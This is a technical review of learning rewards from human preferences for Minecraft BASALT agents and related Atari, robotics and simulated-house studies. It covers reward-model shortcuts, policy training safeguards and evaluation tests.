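- **Landscape.** Human recordings show particular worlds, and a model could memorise them.
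- **Camera motion.** NotYourRL's agent could turn its view only in a few fixed steps, whereas a player's mouse moves freely. A model that sees several frames at once could detect the difference.
- **Time of day.** A full day in Minecraft lasts 20 minutes, so the sun completes about a third of its cycle during an average human attempt at building a house. The light could therefore show which clip came later.
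- **Items.** The bar at the bottom of the screen shows whether the bucket is still full. An empty bucket usually means that the player has made a waterfall, but an agent can also empty it onto flat ground.

Shah and colleagues don't report which features NotYourRL's model used, so these are only possibilities. But Ibarz and colleagues accidentally found that such systems can be very sensitive to small visual differences. They had blanked out the game score slightly differently in the human images and the agent's images, and in the games that depended most on demonstrations, this reduced the agent's score to zero.

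Shortcuts are harder to rule out when there is little labelled video. Even the largest set of individually judged comparisons in the Atari experiments covered at most 340,000 agent steps, under 1% of the agent's experience. The reward model had to learn visual features from those clips alone, and the researchers added noise and several other safeguards to stop it from memorising them. A model probably needs more examples to recognise a Minecraft waterfall, which looks different from every distance and angle, than to recognise the few objects that Atari games show from a fixed viewpoint.

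### Scores that fail when the policy changes

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 error-free comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
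|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts in the comparisons approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction was almost always an improvement. The model learned to reward this movement, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data.

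These models take lists of numbers, such as joint angles, as input instead of images, so poor vision can't explain the failures. The models were accurate on the kinds of attempt in the comparisons, but training led the policies to behave in ways that no comparison had covered. Higher accuracy also did not reliably lead to a better policy. A model that reached 99.5% produced a worse policy than one that had learned from less data and reached 98.5%.

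Ibarz and colleagues saw the same thing in Atari games when they stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. They found no lasting problem when judges regularly made new comparisons, because the judges could mark down the bad behaviour once it became common.

However, updating the reward model changes the reward that the policy is learning to maximise. Chen and colleagues scored the same expert recording with their model after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps, and the two sets of scores differed substantially. Their second model, which judges whether the current view is better than an earlier one, gave more consistent results.

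### Goals that depend on the past

Some of what BASALT's judges cared about isn't visible in the current image. If a village house has a hole in its wall, the agent may have made it or the game may have generated the house that way.

The Atari reward models take four stacked images at a time. In Minecraft, four consecutive frames cover a fifth of a second. That may be long enough for the model to detect an attack on a villager and subtract points as it happens, but the model can't score the final view differently depending on what the agent did two minutes earlier. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this limitation and suggested a recurrent network that processes the whole sequence.

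In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked well, Tien and colleagues found that hiding the information about the food from the reward model cut the robot's success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information, so that information was needed only for learning the reward. This suggests that a BASALT team should have shown its reward model a longer stretch of each attempt, even if its policy had a short memory.

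### Checks that would expose a bad reward model

The most direct check is to have people compare pairs of the agent's own attempts, keep those pairs out of training, and see how often the reward model ranks them the same way. The model in the invented example would be right half the time. Even 30 pairs would be informative, since random guessing gets 20 or more right only about 5% of the time. A team could have collected these comparisons during development, when the ten-hour limit on human feedback didn't apply.

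A team can also check the reward model without new labels by holding out some human recordings from training and comparing their scores with those of the recordings used in training. If the held-out recordings score lower, the model has probably memorised the training recordings, as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator did.

Plotting the reward model's score over a video also helps. For the waterfall task, the score should rise when the water starts to flow and the agent finds a good view of it, and fall if the agent wanders off. A score that climbs steadily in every attempt, good or bad, suggests that the model has learned to predict how much time has passed.

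When a game has a score, researchers can check the reward model's predictions against it. Ibarz and colleagues did this over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Q*bert, the model trained on human answers missed small differences over the short stretches but matched the score well over the long ones. BASALT's tasks have no score, but a team could first test its software on chopping trees, where the game counts the logs.

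A test of a reward model has to include the situations that the newly trained policy reaches. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a measure of how far apart two reward functions are on a chosen set of situations. Models fitted to noisy answers were closer to the true reward than models fitted to perfect answers on the situations in the training comparisons, but further from it on the situations that the trained policies reached.

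A team can use the learned reward to find out whether reward learning or policy training failed. Tien and colleagues scored both of their policies with it. In the reaching task, the spinning robot got 45.0 and the robot that reached the target got 3.4, so policy training had worked and the reward was wrong. If the bad policy had scored lower, policy training would have been at fault. Shah and colleagues don't report whether NotYourRL's agent earned more predicted reward after training, so its policy training may also have failed.

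### Better training pairs

Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each attempt to keep their discriminator from relying on irrelevant details. Neither the person nor the agent has done anything relevant in those frames, so a discriminator that can tell them apart must be using such details. Whenever theirs could, they trained it not to distinguish those frames. In the task with extra blocks, this raised the agent's reward from about 30 to about 180 out of a possible 200. They also had to vary the images at random, for example by changing the brightness and cropping them. Without that, the reward was only about 10.

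This method should suit BASALT, where people and agents begin a task with the same items. It could stop a model from relying on the starting landscape, but not from relying on cues that appear only later, such as the sun's position.

Training on failed attempts helps too. *DenseReward* (2026) describes a model that estimates a robot's progress from video, and reports that leaving failures out of the training data raised the model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131.

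### Pre-trained and general reward models

A reward model can start from a network already trained on other images, so that it doesn't have to learn visual features from the comparisons alone, but the benefit varies greatly. Ibarz and colleagues tried layers from an image classifier and got slight improvements in a few games. *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) later combined NotYourRL's rule of ranking human play above agent play with visual features learned from Minecraft recordings.

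Training a network on Minecraft videos isn't enough to make it a good reward model. Chen and colleagues tested MineCLIP, which other researchers had trained on such videos to measure how well a scene matches a written description. It chose the better image in only 39% to 56% of pairs, depending on the task, which is close to guessing. Agents trained on its scores succeeded in 9% to 31% of attempts, far fewer than with Chen and colleagues' own method.

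More recent reward models learn from many tasks at once. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) took a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and a written instruction, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame. It also predicts which of two videos shows the better attempt.

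Like NotYourRL, Liang and colleagues created their comparisons automatically, but they chose pairs that make shortcuts less useful:

- **Different quality.** Two attempts follow the same instruction, and one is more successful.
- **Different tasks.** The better video is the one that matches the instruction, so skilful behaviour on the wrong task loses.
- **Rewound video.** The model compares part of a successful attempt with a version that runs backwards for some of the time. Both come from the same recording, so the landscape and the person or robot are no help.

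A BASALT team could have made similar pairs from human recordings of the four tasks, but it would have had to hide the item bar because the starting items reveal the task.

Liang and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some of these components and tested them on 976 trajectories from scenes outside the training data. The frame-order column shows how closely the scores rise with time in successful videos. The ranking column shows how well the final scores order failed, partly successful and successful attempts. In both columns, 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

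| Version | Frame order | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Smaller network in place of the vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The top row is especially relevant to NotYourRL. A progress label rises steadily from the start of a successful recording to the end, so it expresses "later beats earlier" as a number. The model trained only on these labels put frames in almost perfect order but was much worse at ranking attempts. If there were no ties, its ranking score of 0.31 means that it ordered about 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. The bottom row suggests that the vision-language model was essential, although its replacement was also much smaller (500 million parameters).

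Better ranking also led to better policies. Liang and colleagues started with a robot policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at a simple task. After up to 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's scores, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% when it used scores from RoboReward, an earlier general reward model. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between the two reward models could be luck on the simple task but is probably real on the two-stage task.

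Robometer was trained on videos of robots and human hands, so a Minecraft team would probably have to train it further. Further training on a set of 11,000 robot trajectories raised its ranking score from 0.44 to 0.80. The vision-language model it was built from reached only 0.10 with the same extra training.

Even then, Robometer would be poorly suited to a rule like "do not harm the village". It reads only eight frames at a time, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its memory of specific events in long tasks. At the end of a five-minute attempt to pen animals, those frames would be about 43 seconds apart, and the agent could easily attack a villager between two of them.

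## Training the agent on the learned reward

Policy training can fail even when the reward model is good. None of the teams that trained Minecraft agents on a learned reward reported enough tests to show whether poor results came from the reward model or from policy training. The fullest published experiment, DIP-RL (2023), used automatic labels instead of human comparisons, and its agent collected fewer logs on average than one trained with a simpler imitation method.

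This step is difficult because the reward changes while the agent is learning from it, training leads the agent to behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and any update can erase something the agent learned by imitation.

### A reward that keeps changing

Every new set of comparisons changes the reward model, so the scores saved with past experience go out of date. Suppose the model scored pouring water at 0.2 when the agent first tried it and would now score it at 0.6. An off-policy method that saved the old score would keep learning from 0.2.

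The usual remedy is to rescore old experience. Ibarz and colleagues store no rewards, and the current reward model scores each image when it is used in training. PEBBLE, an off-policy method for robot control, rescores all of the agent's past experience after each update to the reward model. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested PEBBLE against an on-policy version of the original comparison method on four simulated robot tasks, and PEBBLE did better on most of them. The two methods also use different reinforcement learning algorithms, so rescoring may not explain the whole difference.

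Q-values adjust only gradually after rescoring. Because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, an update to the model could add 0.01 to every frame's score. With a discount γ of 0.99, every Q-value should then rise by 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. Until training has raised them all, actions whose Q-values have already been updated look better than the rest. Ibarz and colleagues limit the problem by rescaling the scores every 100,000 agent steps to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

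Where zero falls on the reward scale matters even more in BASALT, because the agent decides when to end the attempt. If most frames score slightly above zero, the agent gets more reward by standing still until time runs out than by finishing, and if most score slightly below zero, it gets the most by finishing immediately. The Atari experiments avoided this problem by hiding the end of each game from the agent, but a BASALT agent has to end the attempt to take its picture of the waterfall.

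The first reward model is especially risky because it has learned from very few comparisons. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the model for 200 passes over the initial comparisons before the agent started learning, because an agent that follows an untrained model may learn a bad policy it can't recover from.

Still, a changing reward may not be a serious problem in itself. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on a finished, fixed reward model, and they did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the model was still changing.

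### Practice finds the reward model's errors

Policy training selects behaviour with the highest predicted score, so it tends to find behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. For example, if the scores of equally good behaviours contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score among 10 behaviours is about 1.5 points too high on average, and the highest among 1,000 is about 3.2 points too high. More practice can make this problem worse because it lets the agent try more behaviours.

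Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. New comparisons can correct such behaviour, but in BASALT every new round used part of the same ten hours of human feedback.

Training an agent on a learned reward can leave it performing worse than imitation alone would. In the Atari game Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues found that training on preferences made their imitation-trained agent perform much worse unless they also automatically labelled demonstrations as better than the agent's early play.

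### Updates that erase what imitation taught

An agent can lose skills even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain this by dividing a task into situations the agent reaches early and those it reaches only later. At first the agent practises almost entirely on the early situations. The same network controls its behaviour in both, so training on the early situations also changes what it would do in the later ones.

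Researchers ran an experiment in the dungeon game NetHack with a policy cloned from a rule-based program. The policy scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's own score made it worse, and it never recovered. With a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, the same training raised its score to over 10,000.

In another test, a simulated robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object to a particular place, unplug a peg from a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one attempt. The starting policy could already do the last two. Ordinary reinforcement learning from that policy did no better than starting from scratch, because the robot forgot the later skills while learning the earlier ones. With the best safeguard against forgetting, it completed all four stages 80% of the time.

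The waterfall task has the same structure. The agent must walk to a ledge before it can pour the water and frame the view. If a cloned agent rarely pours, nearly all its early updates concern walking, and its small tendency to pour could disappear before any reward strengthens it. Neither competition report includes measurements of whether this happened, but VPT's training on a handwritten reward also stalled without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

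### Three safeguards

One safeguard is a penalty for leaving the earlier policy. VPT's version measures the difference between the two policies in situations that the agent reaches in its own play. Wołczyk and colleagues compare this with measuring it in situations from the data used to train the earlier policy:

own-play penalty = average of KL(π₀(s), π(s)) over situations s in the agent's current play

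stored-data penalty = average of KL(π₀(s), π(s)) over situations s in the earlier training data

As in VPT's penalty, π₀ is the earlier policy and π is the one in training.

The own-play penalty worked best in NetHack, where the starting policy was already reasonably competent. It failed completely on the robot task because the starting policy had never learned the first two stages, so the penalty kept the robot close to useless behaviour in those stages. The stored-data penalty worked best on that task because it preserved the robot's skills in the last two stages while letting it learn the first two.

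A second safeguard is to keep the cloning loss during reinforcement learning. It works much like the stored-data penalty, but compares the policy with what people did rather than with an earlier policy. This should suit BASALT, since the recordings show people pouring water, a step the agent may rarely reach. Ibarz and colleagues kept an imitation loss on the demonstrations throughout training. They also tried phasing it out, but saw no significant improvement.

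The third is to mix demonstrations into the training batches. Ibarz and colleagues delete the agent's oldest experience when storage is full but never the demonstrations, so the agent keeps learning how valuable the human actions were according to the reward model. Wołczyk and colleagues found that keeping old examples this way also worked well on the robot task, though less well than the stored-data penalty.

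All three can keep an agent from improving if they are too strong. Suppose the earlier policy pours with probability 1% on a good ledge, but pouring with probability 50% would work better. The KL divergence between the two is 0.64. At VPT's initial weight of 0.2, this adds about 0.13 to the loss, which a clear reward for pouring could outweigh. At a weight of 20, it would add about 13, and the agent would probably keep walking past ledges.

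### KAIROS's PIQL

In 2022, the team KAIROS used versions of all three safeguards in its method, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL). PIQL extends IQ-Learn, the imitation method that the team obsidian had used the year before, with the VPT network and human preference comparisons.

Milani and colleagues describe a continuous loop. The agent plays with its current policy, people compare videos of its attempts, and a small reward network on top of VPT learns from their answers. The Q-values then learn from the demonstrations and from the learned reward together. Leaving out the weights on each term, the two losses are:

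Q-value loss = IQ-Learn loss + reinforcement learning loss on the learned reward

policy loss = reinforcement learning loss + cloning loss + KL between successive policies

Both parts of the first loss act on the same Q-values. IQ-Learn fits the implied reward, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), to the demonstrations, while the reinforcement learning part pushes it towards the reward model's score. The two parts reinforce each other if people's comparisons favour what the demonstrators did, but if the reward model gives a low score to something the demonstrators often did, the parts push the implied reward in opposite directions and the result depends on how the loss weights them.

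PIQL's KL term compares each policy with the one just before it, while VPT's penalty limits how far the agent can move from a fixed starting policy. PIQL's term limits the size of each step, but many small steps can still add up, so the cloning loss has to keep the agent from drifting too far.

This design makes KAIROS's near-tie with the cloning baseline hard to interpret. The imitation terms could have kept the agent near the baseline's level even if the reward model was useless. The comparisons could also have helped a little while another part of the method made the agent worse.

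### KABasalt's engineering problem

KABasalt planned a more conventional sequence, in which the agent would first learn from demonstrations, through both imitation and preference learning, and then from a reward model trained on people's preferences. To avoid writing every algorithm from scratch, the team tried to connect VPT to two public packages: Imitation, for imitation and reward learning, and Stable-Baselines3, for reinforcement learning.

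These packages expect policies and reward models in a particular format, so the team had to build compatible versions of both from VPT. Milani and colleagues mention many challenges, including incompatible interfaces. VPT carries memory from one step to the next, and it chooses a combination of keys and a camera movement instead of one action from a short list. Both features probably contributed to the difficulty.

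A team that spends its time integrating software has less time to collect comparisons or adjust the training, so KABasalt's low score is weak evidence of how well its intended method would have worked.

### DIP-RL

Novoseller and colleagues, including members of the KAIROS team, published a more controlled experiment in 2023. Their method, DIP-RL, learns a reward from comparisons between human clips and agent clips. They tested it on chopping trees because the game counts the logs, so they could measure success with a count that DIP-RL never received.

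The researchers made the task much easier than a BASALT task. Every attempt began in the same place in the same world, and the agent could collect at most 4 logs. The agent could only attack, jump, move forwards or backwards, and turn its view by a fixed amount. These limits reduced the possible key combinations from more than 8,000 to 24, and the camera movements from 121 to 9.

The researchers recorded 25 demonstrations and used them in three ways:

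- They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image. About 90% of its training images came from BASALT's cave recordings, and the rest from the tree-chopping demonstrations.
- They put demonstrations into the agent's training batches.
- They generated comparisons by labelling every human clip as better than every agent clip, as NotYourRL had done.

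The agent then trained for 800,000 environment steps, about 11 hours of play at normal speed. It used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for scoring highly. The current reward model rescored each batch. The researchers had to penalise large predicted rewards to keep training stable.

The experiments compared DIP-RL with behavioural cloning, with SAC trained on the true reward of 1 per log, and with Soft Q Imitation Learning (SQIL). SQIL has no reward model. It gives each step in the human demonstrations a reward of 1 and each of the agent's own steps a reward of 0, then trains the agent by reinforcement learning. Actions that lead back to situations from the demonstrations therefore get high Q-values.

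| Method | Reward | Demonstrations in training batches | Best attempt | Average logs during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP-RL | Learned from automatic labels | Yes | 4 logs, the human maximum | 2.5 times the true-reward agent's |
| SQIL | 1 for human steps, 0 for agent steps | Yes | Slightly below DIP-RL | 2.8 times the true-reward agent's |
| SAC | True reward | No | About the same as cloning | Reference level |
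| Behavioural cloning | None | It learns only from demonstrations | About the same as SAC | None, as it doesn't play during training |

SQIL averaged 13.8% more logs per attempt than DIP-RL. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that DIP-RL's changing reward may have made its learning unstable, but they did not test this by holding the reward constant. They also point out that DIP-RL could in principle give the agent higher rewards when it does well, whereas SQIL gives all the agent's steps the same reward.

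The similar averages aren't surprising, because both methods start from the same information, namely which steps came from a person. DIP-RL's labels don't depend on the number of logs, so if the agent chops a log while the person in the other clip is walking towards a tree, the person's clip is still the preferred one.

The poor result of the agent trained on the true reward doesn't show that a learned reward is better than a true one. DIP-RL and SQIL had demonstrations in their training batches, but the true-reward agent did not. It also had to collect a log by trial and error before it received any reward. A fair test would have trained SAC on the true reward with the same demonstrations in its batches.

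### What the best attempt and a single run can show

DIP-RL matched human performance only in its best attempt. Scoring by the best attempt favours methods that vary their behaviour and make many attempts, because one lucky success is enough. Suppose one agent collects 4 logs in 1% of its attempts and none in the rest, while another always collects 3. In 300 attempts, the first has a 95% chance of collecting 4 at least once, so it would probably score higher despite averaging only 0.04 logs per attempt.

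Comparing best results puts cloning at a particular disadvantage. The three reinforcement learning methods could take their best result from any point in training, while SAC kept their actions varied and their policies kept changing. The researchers tested the cloned agent after training, when its policy was fixed, and gave no average for it, so the experiment doesn't show whether DIP-RL usually collected more logs than cloning.

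Each reinforcement learning method also had only one training run. The many attempts within a run aren't independent, because early luck can affect everything the agent learns afterwards. If each method's runs had a standard deviation of 20% of their average, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 28%. SQIL's lead of 13.8% would then be weak evidence of a real difference. Lee and colleagues ran each method ten times in B-Pref for this reason.

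DIP-RL's single run shows that an agent can learn to chop trees from a learned reward in 800,000 steps, at least in a world that never changes. It doesn't show how reliably this happens, or whether the agent would succeed among unfamiliar trees.

### How to find the step that failed

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes when an agent trained on human preferences gets a poor score. The reward model may not fit people's answers, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. The people may also make mistakes, or want something different from what the score measures. A team can separate these causes by starting with a task that has a score and replacing one part of the method at a time.

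1. **Train on the true reward.** Start from the cloned policy and use the same algorithm, safeguards and number of steps as in the full method. If the agent doesn't improve on cloning, the fault lies in policy training, and better comparisons are unlikely to fix it.
2. **Train on simulated comparisons.** Have a program compare clips using the true reward, and hide that reward from the agent. If the agent now fails, the likely causes are too few comparisons, badly chosen clips or a reward model that the agent can exploit.
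3. **Train on human comparisons for the same task.** If only this version fails, people are making mistakes or judging something other than the score. Adding random errors to the simulated comparisons shows how much of the loss mistakes alone could explain.
4. **Move to the task without a score.** Have people compare the final agent with one trained in exactly the same way but without the learned reward.

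The organisers recommended something very close to the second stage before the first competition began. In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues suggested testing methods on tree chopping with simulated comparisons, which cost no human time. They gave this formula for the probability that the program prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂)))

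This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the true total reward R in place of the reward model's scores. The parameter β sets how reliable the simulated judge is. If τ₁ contains one more log than τ₂, the judge picks τ₁ 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, the judge picks at random.

The formula also gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred when neither contains a log, which would be common with short clips. Lee and colleagues simulate judges who can call such a pair equal or skip it. In their hardest walking task, these judges were more useful than one who always picked the clip with the higher reward. Both methods they tested often did badly when the judge gave wrong answers, including a judge who was wrong 10% of the time. A team should therefore include some wrong answers in the second stage, or its method will look better than it is. Even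 with wrong answers, the robot tasks were easier than Minecraft because they used physical measurements instead of images as inputs and had dense true rewards.

A BASALT team might well have failed at the first stage, as the 2019 agents did at chopping trees. However, a 2022 team could have started from the much stronger VPT.

The table shows which of these tests the Minecraft attempts reported.

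| Attempt | True reward | Simulated comparisons | Human comparisons | Agent without the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotYourRL, 2021 | None reported | None reported | No, automatic labels only | Yes, but the team compared the two informally |
| KAIROS, 2022 | None reported | None reported | Yes | Only the organisers' cloning baseline |
| KABasalt, 2022 | None reported | None reported | Intended | Only the organisers' cloning baseline |
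| DIP-RL, 2023 | Yes, but without demonstrations in the batches | No, automatic labels only | No | SQIL and cloning |

DIP-RL's automatic labels aren't based on the log count, so they aren't simulated comparisons. The researchers had that count and could have simulated comparisons between the agent's own clips with little extra work.

The most useful missing test for KAIROS is to run PIQL several times with the preference term switched off. The team has published its code, so other researchers could still run this test.

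## Where comparisons have improved on imitation, and what differed

Human preferences have improved a cloned agent in at least one simulated 3D world, in a DeepMind study that used about 5.1 million human judgements. Two smaller studies, one in a console game and one in Minecraft, got clear gains from far fewer labels, but nearly all of those labels came from the researchers' own rule or the game's reward. In all three studies, the agent could already do much of what the researchers wanted before preference training began, whereas the cloned BASALT agents mostly could not.

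### Five million marks in a simulated house

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained agents in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of toys and furniture. In each five-minute episode, one player gives instructions or asks questions, and the other responds. The researchers first trained an agent by behavioural cloning on recordings of two people playing together. People then gave instructions to this agent, and raters watched videos of the episodes and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. The raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, including some in which a person played the agent's part or took over from it.

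That is about 30,000 hours of video. A BASALT team that spent all ten of its hours on comparisons, at five seconds each, would have collected 7,200 judgements, about 700 times fewer.

The raters never compared two episodes. Abramson and colleagues thought that two free-form interactions, with different rooms and instructions, were too dissimilar to compare easily. Instead, they turned the marks into comparisons between moments of the same episode. The reward model gives a utility U(t) to everything that has happened up to time t. If a later time t′ follows t with only positive marks in between, then

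P(t′ preferred to t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(t′) − U(t))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to one trajectory cut off at two points. If there are only negative marks in between, the earlier moment is the preferred one. Training ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them, and pushes the two utilities together if there are none. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

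r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Only changes in utility count, so the choice of zero point can't encourage an agent to stand still or finish early, as it could in BASALT.

The researchers also tried a network that predicted the marks directly and used its predictions as rewards. The agent trained on these rewards still beat cloning, but did significantly worse than the one trained with the comparison formula.

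The reward model had the same design as the agent, including its memory, and started from the cloned agent's parameters. It continued to learn from human demonstrations while it learned from the marks. The researchers created extra bad examples by swapping in an instruction from another episode, which made good behaviour wrong for its new instruction. (Robometer's training pairs later used a similar trick.)

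The agent trained in a recreation of the starting room from a recorded episode, acting freely while the human's instructions from that episode were replayed. Training included a behavioural cloning loss throughout, so the agent learned from both demonstrations and the reward model.

One test comes close to the comparison that KAIROS never reported. The agent had to put one object next to another, and a program checked the result. Cloning stopped improving the agent after about 700,000 training updates. Adding the learned reward at that point roughly doubled the success rate. Across six such tasks, the 71-million-parameter agent trained with the learned reward also beat a cloned agent with 165 million parameters.

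Human ratings gave the same result. The researchers took 162 difficult moments from recorded episodes, had each agent continue from each one ten times, and asked people whether the attempts succeeded. The agent with the learned reward did significantly better than both cloned agents. In live five-minute sessions, people rated 89% of its interactions successful, significantly more than for the cloned agent. Abramson and colleagues report this as 92% or 93% of the human success rate, which implies people succeeded about 96% of the time.

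Another agent, trained on the exact, programmed rewards for the six checkable tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly when people rated it on the 162 moments. This supports the argument for learning a reward when a program can't recognise everything people want.

The researchers also repeated the whole process for tower-building. They collected 55,000 episodes, trained a new agent, collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent, and trained again. Each round improved the result, and the second agent scored higher than people. If those episodes lasted the usual five minutes, people spent about 10,000 hours giving instructions for this one task, not counting the time spent marking videos.

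Learned rewards improved movement more than question answering, which is encouraging for Minecraft. However, Abramson and colleagues warn that marks on immediate progress can make an agent short-sighted. For example, after making a waterfall, an agent has to walk away from it to get a good view, and a rater might mark the first few steps as wandering off.

### Choosing among things the agent can already do

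A hundred comparisons can be enough for a much simpler task. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for Xbox. Players start on a small island and use one of three jump pads to reach the main island, which takes a good player about ten seconds. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the pad they chose.

An agent trained by behavioural cloning on 9,875 hours of human play reached one of three jump pads in 56% of attempts. More cloning on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89%. The agent now used all three pads, and about a third of its attempts ended at the left one. An agent acting at random never reached any of them.

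A program then compared the agent's attempts. It ranked reaching the chosen pad above reaching another pad, and reaching any pad above reaching none. When two attempts had the same outcome, it ranked the shorter one higher. Unlike NotYourRL's rules, these rules ranked the agent's own attempts by the result the researchers wanted.

The reward model was a small network that took the cloned agent's encoding of the video as input. After training on about 100 comparisons, it ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make those 100 comparisons in under an hour. Because the program compared every attempt with every other, 100 comparisons required about 15 attempts.

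The researchers also tried a reward model that saw each image through a fixed random transformation. It was less accurate at every number of comparisons. For the right-hand pad, its accuracy fell to around 20% as the number of comparisons increased. Most successful trips to that pad started from the same point, and they suspect the model learned to prefer short attempts from there.

This test shows that the agent's knowledge helps, but it probably exaggerates how much. The agent's features summarised about three seconds of play, while the random features came from single images and never improved with training. A fairer comparison would have used a network that learned its own features from the same clips.

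The agent then practised for 9,600 attempts, about a day of play at normal speed. Its loss for one attempt was

loss = − r̂ · Σₜ log π(aₜ | recent images)

where r̂ is the reward model's score for the whole attempt, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is the cloning loss applied to the agent's own actions and multiplied by the score, so the agent imitates its better attempts more strongly.

The agent learned to use the left pad consistently, but reached the right pad only about 40% of the time. The reward model was equally accurate for both pads. But only 1% of the agent's earlier successes at the right pad had begun from the two starting points on the right. From those points, it almost never did anything that earned the full reward.

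The researchers largely fixed this by adding a stage they call preference fine-tuning. Before practice begins, the reward model ranks the attempts used to train it, and the agent clones the top 20%. In the formula, this sets r̂ to 1 for those attempts and 0 for the rest. With this stage and a reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons, the agent reached either pad almost every time after the same day of practice. A BASALT team could have added this stage without any new play, but it would have helped little if none of the agent's attempts included a waterfall.

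The study doesn't show that comparisons are better than demonstrations for specifying a goal. The cloned agent had learned from recordings for all three pads, so nothing in its training indicated which one to choose. Jelley and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative of cloning only the 100 recordings for the chosen pad. Practice did make the agent more reliable, though. After cloning, about 10% of its attempts had reached no pad, even though all 300 recordings were successful.

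### Preference learning in Minecraft without a reward model

*Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) improved two existing Minecraft agents, GROOT and STEVE-1, without changing their policies. These agents receive a goal as well as the screen image. The agent converts a prompt, such as a video or text, into this goal, which is a list of 512 numbers. Preference Goal Tuning adjusts only those numbers.

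The agent first plays a few hundred short attempts at a task. The researchers keep those with the highest and lowest game rewards and pair each good attempt A with a bad attempt B. They then minimise

loss = log(1 + exp(−β(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))))

where, for each attempt,

ℓ = Σₜ log [π(aₜ | oₜ, g) / π(aₜ | oₜ, g₀)]

g₀ is the original goal, g is the adjusted goal, and β (set to 0.6) controls the strength of the preference signal. ℓ measures how much more probable the attempt's actions have become under the adjusted goal, and it replaces the reward model's total in the Bradley–Terry formula. This approach is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

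Before any adjustment, ℓ is zero for both attempts and the loss is 0.69. If the new goal makes A's actions twice as probable overall and B's half as probable, the loss falls to 0.36. The agent can then play new attempts with the adjusted goal and repeat the process.

In worlds like those used for tuning, performance improved by an average of 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1 across 17 tasks. These averages are relative gains, and a few tasks with very low starting scores inflate them. GROOT's largest gain, 517%, was a rise in success from 1.2% to 7.4%. The median gains were 34% for GROOT and 30% for STEVE-1. STEVE-1's average also leaves out two tasks that it never completed before or after tuning.

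Zhao and colleagues also compared preference training with cloning only the good attempts. They tested both methods on GROOT, adjusting either the goal or the whole policy. They scored wood collecting and exploratory mining by game reward, and the other two tasks by success rate.

| Task | Before | Goal only: cloning | Goal only: preferences | Whole policy: cloning | Whole policy: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
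| Collect wood | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.62 | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| Mine obsidian | 42.0% | 18.2% | 57.2% | 15.0% | 62.2% |
| Explore by mining | 4.91 | 4.76 | 6.58 | 4.80 | 6.00 |
| Use a tool on a pumpkin | 48.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% | 48.6% | 58.4% |

Preference training outperformed cloning on every task, but the cloning here copied the agent's own best attempts rather than human demonstrations. The table therefore shows the value of learning from bad attempts as well as good ones, but not that preference training beats the kind of cloning used in BASALT.

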